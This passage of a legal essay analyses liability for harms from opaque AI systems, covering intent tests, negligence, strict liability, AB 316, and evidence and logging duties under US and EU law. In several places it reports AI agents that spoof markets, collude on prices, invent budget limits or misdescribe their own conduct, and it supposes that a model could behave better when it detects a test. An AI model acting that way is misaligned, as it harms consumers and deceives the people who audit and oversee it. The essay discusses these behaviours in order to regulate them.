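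The test can also give the wrong answer. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. The mathematical proof that behavior reveals an agent's reasons assumes the agent responds optimally to every change, which real models don't do.

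The definition also covers only direct intent. Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, and many laws would hold him responsible for that, but under the definition the car's destruction is a side effect. The definition therefore suits rules that require a purpose, such as the ban on spoofing, better than rules that require only knowledge.

### Whether a machine's purpose shifts the blame

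Even a perfect test would establish only what the program was trying to do. Saying the firm had the same purpose is a fiction, because nobody there had it. The law often uses such fictions, including corporate intent. But when a court imputes an employee's intent to a company, at least one person had that intent, and a prosecutor can usually charge that person too. When the court imputes a program's purpose instead, the firm might pay a fine while its managers say the machine formed the plan.

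Gervais and Nay reply that attribution keeps responsibility with people and companies, because the AI system never becomes a defendant. They think treating the system's behavior as legally meaningless is more dangerous, since the developer, the deployer and the user can then each blame its autonomy. Their answer works well for civil claims, where the main question is who should pay, but less well for individual blame, because a finding against the firm doesn't show which manager, if any, did something wrong.

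*Operational Agency* offers a more cautious use of the fiction. It treats a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for care, then uses these as evidence about the people who built and deployed the system. If a test shows that the trading program aims to move prices, the court would then ask who chose its goal, who saw the test results and who kept it running. This protects innocent employees better, but the original gap remains if none of those people knew the program's aim.

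For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay accept that gap. They reject finding a machine guilty because punishment requires someone who can deserve blame. They would rely mainly on the recklessness of the people who deploy a system, but the US ban on spoofing doesn't cover recklessness.

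## Liability that does not depend on intent

When a trading program learns to spoof, the law could hold the firm liable without proof of intent, either for carelessness or simply for the harm. A duty of reasonable care would remove much of the protection that opacity gives against a finding of intent. Strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, would remove all of it, but neither rule would make hidden harm easier to detect.

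### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare an AI program to an agent that acts for someone else and creates risks but has no intentions. They would therefore judge the people who design and use AI by objective standards, which depend on what someone did rather than what they were thinking. They argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

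An objective standard can be a duty of reasonable care. Where a statute requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, a court would instead ask whether the people behind the program acted reasonably. For the trading firm, the court might ask whether it tested the program on past market data before launch and monitored how often the program cancelled orders. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, the higher duty would still apply, so a financial adviser who owes clients the highest care would owe them the same care when using a program.

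The other form is presumed intent. The law would treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people behind it responsible. This goes further than the tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite in support, which applies to someone who *knows* that a result is certain or substantially certain. Presumed intent would also turn many disparate-impact claims into claims of intentional discrimination, because an employer can often foresee that a hiring network will reject more women. The duty of care seems the better form.

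Ayres and Balkin also argue that legal tests of a person's mental state exist to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some understanding of how threatening they were. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people might censor their own lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit can't silence it, but the person who deploys it can still be deterred from doing something lawful. For example, a market maker might stop offering prices if a court could later decide that its cancelled orders looked misleading.

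A duty of care also does not fully achieve the equal treatment that Ayres and Balkin want. If a human trader spoofs while doing his job, his employer is liable for his intent no matter how well it supervised him. But a firm whose program does the same thing is not liable if it took reasonable care. A firm could therefore still reduce its liability by replacing its traders with a well-tested program.

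### When "nobody could have foreseen it" becomes the defense

US courts often explain negligence in civil cases with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), under which skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose a bank could compare its model's appraisals with recent sale prices for $50,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that the appraisals are inflated and would cost investors $20 million, the expected harm is $2 million and the bank should run the comparison. It doesn't matter that nobody at the bank suspected a problem.

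The bank can still use the model's opacity to dispute P, by replying that the probability looked tiny to any reasonable person at the time because no one could have predicted what the model would do. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then considers it when deciding whether the defendant broke that duty, and again when deciding whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness.

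Abungu's main example is a hospital whose AI agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unexpected interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data. In states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts at the duty stage, this argument could end the case before a jury hears it. It is less likely to succeed in Oregon, where courts effectively presume at that stage that the harm was foreseeable.

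Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Anyone who has read the simulations of learned spoofing can foresee that a profit-seeking program might manipulate prices, though hardly anyone could foresee that it would place deceptive copper orders on a particular morning. Abungu proposes that judges use broad categories when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care. They would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it was caused by an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment, meaning its pursuit of goals that people didn't want. The developer could still persuade a jury that it took reasonable care or that the injury was too remote.

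Abungu argues, as Kroll and colleagues did, that opacity is a design choice. Developers who give up transparency for accuracy therefore shouldn't be able to cite the resulting unpredictability as an excuse. This argument is strong for a model that scores loan applications, where a transparent alternative may work nearly as well. It is weaker for an agent that negotiates contracts in ordinary English, because no simple, readable program can do that and the developer can only choose between an opaque agent and no agent.

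The proposal also addresses only part of the problem of strategic opacity, because it covers only personal injury claims against developers. Overcharged tenants, misled investors and rejected job applicants mostly lose money or opportunities, and US courts are much more reluctant to impose a duty of care for purely financial losses. Legislators would probably have to create such a duty.

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* points out that the companies that could discover how a model is likely to fail have the least reason to look. In one well-known experiment, researchers found that a model that seemed very good at recognizing wolves was recognizing snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A customer would not have guessed this, but a developer could have found it by testing the model on pictures of wolves on grass.

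Negligence law gives developers less reason to avoid looking for problems in their models, because liability depends on what they should have known. But a claimant still has to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the problem, which is difficult if nobody in the industry runs such tests. Courts can find that a whole industry is careless, so the absence of a customary test isn't a complete defense. Rane also proposes that regulators require tests before release and make companies publish the results.

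### Strict liability and the choice to use a model

Under strict liability, the bank would pay for losses caused by inflated appraisals even if it had run every reasonable test. It would gain nothing by arguing that nobody intended or foresaw the errors.

Bathaee considers strict liability a poor general solution. It is supposed to make people take precautions, but he argues that they can't guard against harm they can't anticipate, or tell how much insurance to buy. Large companies might accept the risk of a ruinous judgment, while new companies would stay out of the market, which would reduce innovation and competition.

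The first part of this objection is incomplete because a company can always take the precaution of not using the model. Suppose an opaque pricing model earns a retailer $3 million a year more than a transparent one, after paying for reasonable tests. It also causes $5 million of harm to customers that no known test would prevent, while the transparent model causes none. Under negligence, the retailer pays nothing because it took reasonable care, and it keeps the extra $3 million. Under strict liability, it would pay $5 million and be $2 million worse off than with the transparent model, so it should choose the transparent one. If the harm were only $1 million, the retailer would keep the opaque model, compensate its customers and still be $2 million better off.

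To make this choice, the retailer needs only a rough estimate of the total harm, not the ability to foresee any particular mistake. It could get that estimate by trying the model on 1 percent of its customers. Similarly, insurers need a record of past losses more than an explanation of them. Trials and loss records are less useful for a new model that might cause a rare disaster, because a short trial would probably not reveal the danger and insurers would have no record to use.

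Bathaee partly accepts this reasoning. Under his sliding scale, a court would consider whether it was reasonable to deploy an unsupervised, opaque model at all. He also accepts what amounts to strict liability where a failure could badly hurt others, such as in medical procedures or closely connected markets. That exception would cover many trading programs.

His worry about new companies is harder to answer. A startup with $2 million can't pay a $50 million judgment. That might keep a cautious founder out of the market. A reckless one might enter anyway, go bankrupt after an accident and leave the victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance would protect the victims, but it would be another expense that large companies can afford more easily than startups.

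Strict liability also requires legislators to define the harm without mentioning a state of mind. This is fairly easy for a false appraisal. But deleting intent from the ban on spoofing would prohibit cancelled orders, and deleting agreement from the law on price fixing would prohibit high prices or prices that match a rival's. Legislators would first need a substitute for the mental element, such as the EU's test for misleading signals or an audit of pricing data.

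Ayres and Balkin mention a compromise that two US senators proposed in December 2023. The bill would have dropped the scienter requirement for certain securities violations involving AI and made firms liable unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Because a careful firm would have a defense, this is closer to negligence with the burden of proof on the firm than to strict liability, which is what Ayres and Balkin call it.

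### Deception without an intent to deceive

Consumer-protection law already applies an objective standard of this kind. A business breaks US law if it misleads, or is likely to mislead, consumers who are acting reasonably. Willis notes in *Deception by Design* that neither federal law nor most state laws require proof that the business meant to mislead. Legislators left intent out partly because it is hard to prove.

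Willis argues that businesses can still escape these laws by letting software design their websites and advertisements. For example, a streaming service could have a program test thousands of cancellation pages and keep the versions that lose the fewest subscribers. One successful version might make people think they have cancelled when they haven't, even if nobody at the company asked for that. Willis says that if deceiving consumers is profitable, a system that optimizes only for profit will "inevitably" do it. That is probably too strong, since the program has to find the deceptive version, and that version has to remain profitable after complaints and refunds. But the prediction is plausible for a company that tests many pages and measures only sales.

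The lack of human intent hurts the case against the streaming service even though the law doesn't require it. An email that says "make the cancel button hard to find" would be powerful evidence that the page misleads people. Without such emails, a claimant has to rely on the pages themselves, and personalization makes that difficult for two reasons:

- **The audience is unusual.** A page may mislead only tired parents who open it on a phone late at night. A judge who asks how a reasonable consumer would read it, or an expert who shows it to volunteers in an office, may find nothing wrong.
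- **There are too many pages.** If the service uses 5,000 versions and an expert needs 400 volunteers to test each one, the full experiment would take two million people.

Willis proposes that if a claimant shows that customers made a purchase because of a false belief about something important, courts should presume that the business caused the belief. The business could rebut the presumption by showing that the belief came from elsewhere. A second proposal would make it an unfair practice to profit from customers' confusion, whoever caused it.

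Either proposal would work well against an opaque system. A claimant could ask 1,000 people whom the service is still charging whether they think they have cancelled. If 300 say yes, nobody has to find out which of the 5,000 pages misled them or how the program produced it. But the second proposal could be unfair to a business whose customers got a false idea from a newspaper and never told the business. It would be fairer if it applied only when the business knew, or should have known, that customers were confused.

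Enforcement of these laws is also weak. Willis points out that many victims never complain, that their contracts often prevent them from suing, and that regulators lack staff and impose fines too small to deter companies.

### What California's AB 316 does

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, uses this case to explain why the state should rule out such a defense, although it found no example of the defense succeeding.

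California's AB 316, which added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused a harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defense, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault.

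Business groups had worried that an earlier version of the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators added clarifications in September 2025. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as narrow and points out that it does not create strict liability.

The foreseeability exception gives developers a good deal of room to benefit from a model's opacity. A developer can't escape responsibility by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do, and support that with the same evidence of the agent's unpredictability. A judge will sometimes struggle to tell the two arguments apart.

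AB 316 also doesn't help a plaintiff prove intent where a claim requires it. Suppose a woman in California sues an employer for disparate treatment after its network rejects her. If the employer replies that nobody there meant to exclude women, it is denying that she has proved a wrong, not blaming the network for one. The law would help her more with a disparate-impact claim, where the employer might otherwise have tried to blame the network.

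### How the options compare

| Rule | Does opacity still help on the mental element? | Does it still help against detection? | What lawful use might the rule deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Somewhat, if the harm seems unforeseeable | Yes, and it can also hide a missing precaution | Models that are expensive to test |
| Presumed intent | Somewhat, for the same reason | Yes | Job-related hiring models with unequal results |
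| Strict liability | No | Yes | Useful models from companies that can't get insurance |
| Consumer-deception law | Only by removing persuasive evidence | Yes, especially when every customer sees a different page | Harmless personalization |
| AB 316 | Yes, if the claim requires intent | Yes | Very little |

None of these rules helps a customer who doesn't know that a model has harmed her. Strict liability can even make concealment more valuable. In the earlier example, an opaque model that cut the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.2 saved its deployer $10 million once intent no longer mattered. If liability required proof of intent, and a court would find intent only one time in ten with either kind of model, the same drop would save only $1 million. A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore has more reason to require audits or reporting.

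For financial harm, a duty of reasonable care seems the better starting point when a practical test exists, as it does for appraisals and hiring. Deployers then know what they have to do, and the duty protects those that do it. Strict liability makes more sense when no affordable test would catch the problem and the deployer keeps the profit, because the victims would otherwise pay for the deployer's decision to use the model.

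### Whether punishment should follow

People who win a private antitrust suit in a US federal court recover three times what they lost. One argument for treble damages is that they make up for the chance that a violator is never caught, and this argument doesn't depend on blame. If a cartel overcharges customers by $10 million and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, its expected payment under ordinary damages is $3.3 million, so it can still expect to profit. Trebling raises the expected payment to $10 million. The same calculation applies when software overcharges customers without anyone intending it.

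Even so, legislators should hesitate to award treble damages without fault. If customers can easily detect the harm, a blameless deployer would pay far more than the harm it caused and might give up a useful model. Higher damages also increase the reward for hiding the harm. It would be fairer to make every liable deployer compensate its victims, and to reserve treble damages for deployers that knew about the problem, ignored a warning or concealed what happened. Copyright law makes a similar distinction. As Ayres and Balkin note, a copyright owner can win without proving intent, but willful infringers face statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work.

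Criminal punishment needs a stronger justification than civil liability does. Ayres and Balkin would judge people who use AI by whether they took reasonable care instead of by their purpose, and they name criminal law among the areas where intent matters. If their rule were applied literally to the ban on spoofing, someone could go to prison for testing a program badly. Gervais and Nay warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would damage the credibility of criminal law. They would leave most harm from AI to civil suits and regulators.

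Gervais and Nay suggest using endangerment offenses in high-risk settings. The *Model Penal Code* already makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. Legislators could write a similar offense for deploying an inadequately controlled AI system. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew the deployment was dangerous, but not that he intended or predicted what the system did. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that a broad version could discourage innovation. A narrow one could still cover an executive who launches a trading program after reading that it manipulated prices in every test, but not one whose program passed every reasonable test.

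## Records, disclosure and the burden of proof

If an executive launched a trading program after reading that it manipulated prices in every test, a prosecutor seeking to convict him needs the test reports and some evidence that he read them, but does not have to explain how the program works. Much of the best evidence of a deployer's purpose is in ordinary business records like these, which are available only if someone created and kept them before the dispute began.

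### What each record can prove

A model looks finished by the time it reaches court, but *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) argues that judges should examine the design choices behind it, including which problems its designers considered someone else's responsibility. The paper notes that courts already examine design choices in product liability and copyright cases. The records below would let them do the same when deciding intent.

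| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the deployer asked for, and whether that matches what it says it wanted | Whether it expected an unlawful method |
| Training data choices | That someone kept or removed particular data, such as employment gaps | The reason, unless notes or emails give it |
| Prompts | Direct instructions to a language model, such as "avoid price wars" | Conduct that no instruction mentioned |
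| Rejected alternatives | That the deployer had another option and knew how it compared | Whether cost or accuracy explains the choice |
| Test reports | What the deployer knew, and from what date | Whether it wanted the result |
| Overrides | How staff treated the outputs | The purpose of people who never intervened |
| Logs | Which version made a decision, and from what inputs | Why the deployer was using that version |

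Proving purpose usually takes several of these records. Suppose the employer compared two hiring networks that predicted sales equally well, and chose the one that selected 90 women over the one that selected 115. The test report and the rejected network together prove that the employer knew about the difference and had an alternative. If the files give no other reason for the decision, a jury could infer that the employer chose the first network because it selected fewer women, the kind of motive *Feeney* requires. Without a record of the rejected network, the same decision would look innocent.

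Overrides can be even more revealing because they are human decisions. A manager who overrules the network only when it selects a woman has shown his own preference, however opaque the network is.

### Changing one input at a time

An expert with a working copy of the model can often find out what drove a decision without understanding how the model works. Suppose the model gave a score of 41 to a woman with an employment gap, and the employer interviewed only people who scored at least 60. The expert removes only the gap from her application and runs it again. If the score rises to 66, she missed the interview because of the gap. If changing only her graduation year leaves the score at 41, the year made no difference by itself. By repeating the test on every application, the expert can count how many women missed an interview because of an employment gap.

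This method can miss causes that overlap. Suppose the network rejects anyone with either an employment gap or a part-time job, and the applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the result, so the test wrongly suggests that neither mattered. The expert has to change both together. With 20 inputs there are only 190 pairs to try, but more than a million combinations of any size.

The expert also needs the version of the model that made the decision. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the expert has to run each test many times. Even a perfect result shows only what caused the decision inside the model. Proof that women missed out on interviews because of employment gaps would strongly support a disparate-impact claim, but a woman suing for disparate treatment must still show that somebody intended that result.

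### Model explanations as evidence

A language model can write out its reasoning, and researchers use interpretability tools to try to infer what a network is doing from its internal activity. As of the end of 2026, written reasoning and these tools can both give investigators useful leads, but neither is reliable enough to prove on its own why a model acted.

A model's description of its own behavior is sometimes false. Fish and colleagues received a reply from ChatGPT that it would not lead a seller to collude, but GPT-4 agents in their experiments set prices above the competitive level. The agents in Gervais and Nay's negotiations invented budget limits. A court should therefore check a model's account against other records. The vending agent's message that its price coordination had succeeded is fairly good evidence because the price of water did rise.

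If an opaque model behaves better when its inputs look like a test, it could pass a court-ordered inspection even after breaking the law in ordinary use. Logs of its real decisions would then be better evidence than new tests.

Interpretability tools can't replace logs. Cofone and Strandburg point to work that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2024 on finding concepts inside large language models. But finding that a model represents a concept, such as a person's sex, doesn't prove that the concept determined a particular decision. A claimant's expert also usually has less time and less access to the model than its developer does, and people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

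These problems mostly concern language models. A network that only scores job applications doesn't generate explanations of its scores and can't detect when it is being tested, so changing its inputs remains a good way to examine it.

### Inspection under a protective order

A US court can order a company to hand over a model under a protective order, which often restricts access to the other side's lawyers and experts. Cofone and Strandburg add that a judge can examine the material privately and then decide how much further disclosure should go.

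Courts don't always order disclosure. Selbst and colleagues cite criminal cases in which Florida and Arizona courts refused to give defendants the source code of breath-testing machines because the defendants had not shown that it was material or that they needed it enough. This reasoning is partly circular, since a defendant can rarely say what is wrong with a program before seeing it. The Third Circuit avoided a similar problem when it let hotel guests sue without requiring them to explain the pricing software first.

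### Destroyed evidence and presumptions

Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence spoliation. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it loses them because it didn't take reasonable steps, and they can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge remedy the harm to the other side, for example by letting that side tell the jury about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavorable, or enter judgment against the party, only after finding that it acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information.

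The claimant therefore faces an intent requirement again, at the stage where they most need help. An employer that overwrites its network every Sunday can truthfully say it does this to keep the predictions current. If it carries on after receiving a complaint, it may seem careless rather than dishonest. A judge could more easily infer intent if the employer kept every version for its engineers except those from the disputed months. But the rule covers only records that once existed, so it doesn't apply to an employer that never kept any.

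A broader rule would have courts presume facts against any party that can't explain its system. If an employer can't produce the version of its system that rejected an applicant, the court could presume that this version penalized employment gaps, because an expert could have checked for that. Presuming that the employer wanted to exclude women would go much further and treat a disorganized employer like a prejudiced one. The narrower presumption seems right for civil cases, although the claimant would still have to prove purpose from other evidence.

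The prosecution has to prove intent even when a deployer can't explain its model. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts.

### Cofone and Strandburg's staged disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg expect companies to use secrecy strategically, so they would not leave disclosure to companies' discretion or wait for a lawsuit. They start with the model's error profile, which is how often it makes each kind of mistake for each group.

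Suppose that 40 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women who apply for the sales jobs are suitable. The network selects 300 of the 1,000 men and 90 of the 500 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people it rejected | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Unsuitable people it selected | 50 of 600 (8.3%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) |
| All mistakes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

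The network's overall error rates for women and men are close, but it is more likely to reject a suitable woman than a suitable man, and less likely to accept an unsuitable woman than an unsuitable man. The employer may hardly notice, because it still finds enough good salespeople. An average error rate can hide even larger differences between groups. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a model is wrong 10 percent of the time overall, but 3 percent of the time for one group and 35 percent for another. That is possible if the second group makes up about 22 percent of the people.

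Their proposal would then work as follows:

1. The developer calculates the error profile. The employer publishes it, together with the share of each group that the network selects and an explanation of the method.
2. A strong disparity creates a rebuttable presumption in favor of further disclosure, and the employer has to justify the pattern. It might show that it had little data about women and that getting more would be very expensive.
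3. If the justification fails, the employer discloses more, beginning with facts that applicants can't exploit, such as the objective, the data sources and how well the data represent women.
4. More sensitive details go to a smaller audience, such as an independent auditor, an expert agency, or the lawyers and experts in a lawsuit. What they find determines whether the employer must disclose anything else.

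The presumption is that the employer may have put its own interests ahead of the public's, not that it intended to discriminate. Cofone and Strandburg use error patterns as a reason to investigate, so no one has to decide at the outset whether the patterns prove illegal discrimination. A woman suing for disparate treatment would benefit indirectly, because the later stages could give her the records of the employer's choices.

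The employer doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed, so Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more closely. In the example, a careful review of 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women would usually put the rate of wrongful rejection at about 27 to 45 percent for men and 51 to 66 percent for women, which is enough to reveal the gap. The result would be misleading if the reviewers shared the managers' prejudices. When a company has no usable error rates, Cofone and Strandburg would let a marked difference in selection rates trigger the presumption instead.

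### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU has adopted some duties that apply before any dispute, but it has postponed them. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers and deployers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to tell individuals when it helps to make decisions about them.

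According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Legislators delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

These rules leave three gaps in the evidence of intent. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include hotel pricing or securities trading, although separate EU financial rules require high-frequency traders to record their orders, including cancelled ones. Six months is short, since a cartel may operate for years before anyone suspects it. And a log can meet the Act's requirements without recording why the deployer chose the system.

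Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* says that the Act prescribes no format or fields, and that ordinary logs may not satisfy a regulator who wants proof that nobody changed them. Kroll and colleagues discuss a technique that helps, called a cryptographic commitment. The deployer calculates a short digital fingerprint of the model or log and gives it to an outsider at the time. If anyone later alters the file, its fingerprint no longer matches. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, so it doesn't endanger a trade secret. It proves only that the file hasn't changed, so the deployer could still have left something out of it.

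### Presumed defects under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further on the burden of proof. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understood form. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

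The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so a company can't meet it just by showing that it didn't understand its own model.

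These rules address opacity directly, but they concern harm from products, not intent. They cover death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The rules would therefore not help an overcharged hotel guest or a deceived investor. They also mainly target manufacturers, so a company that only uses someone else's model will often fall outside them.

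A separate proposal for an AI liability directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The European Commission formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a year later, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

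### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Cofone and Strandburg accept that trade secrecy is most justified for an accurate model that was expensive to build. The justification is much weaker for a model that makes many mistakes, since society has little reason to reward it, and for one that a government has already paid a vendor to develop. In either case, courts can limit the risk that secrets leak. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists restricted access to documents, limits on who attends hearings, and redaction as options under the EU directive. An auditor can also keep secrets, but may be reluctant to report bad results if they depend on the company for future work.

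Gaming is a problem when people can easily change what the model measures. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of police identifying gang members by watching a hideout. The method is accurate until the gang finds out and moves. Details such as which hideout the police watch should go only to an overseer. Publishing how often the police are wrong would not reveal the location.

The cost to small firms is a better objection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that those changes do simplify some duties for smaller organizations. But small firms may also have too few applicants to measure error rates reliably, which simpler paperwork can't fix. If only ten suitable women apply, rejecting one by mistake raises the error rate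 for suitable women by ten percentage points. It would make more sense for the vendor to combine results from all its customers, if its contracts let it use their data.

### Duties that must apply before a dispute

A company can avoid many disclosure rules by recording less. Even the EU directive requires a defendant to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a manufacturer that never kept a log may have nothing to withhold. A presumption could still apply if safety law required the log. Cofone and Strandburg propose making an error profile a condition of using the model. They treat a company's inability to produce one as a warning sign and suggest that policymakers might ban further use.

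Inspection, protective orders and detailed explanations can wait until somebody sues. The following duties can't, because nobody can reliably recreate the evidence later:

- **Keep each version** that makes important decisions, with a fingerprint held by an outsider. A deployer that rents a language model usually has no copy, so this duty has to fall on the vendor.
- **Log each decision**, including its inputs, the model version and any human override.
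- **Write down the choices**, including the objective, the data and the alternatives that the deployer rejected.
- **Test the results by group** at regular intervals, with a safe harbor for companies that correct what they find.
- **Settle access in the contract**, so that the vendor and its customers can't each refer a claimant to the other.

Companies should keep copies of their models at least until the deadline to sue has passed. Storage would be cheap for a hiring network, whose weekly copies might fill a few gigabytes a year, but expensive for large models. A company that trains large models could keep only the versions it put into use.

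A duty to keep records also needs a consequence that applies regardless of why a record is missing. If the employer failed to keep a version of the model that the law required it to keep, a court could presume what that version would have shown without first finding that the employer intended to deprive anyone of evidence. The employer could rebut the presumption with backups or other records.
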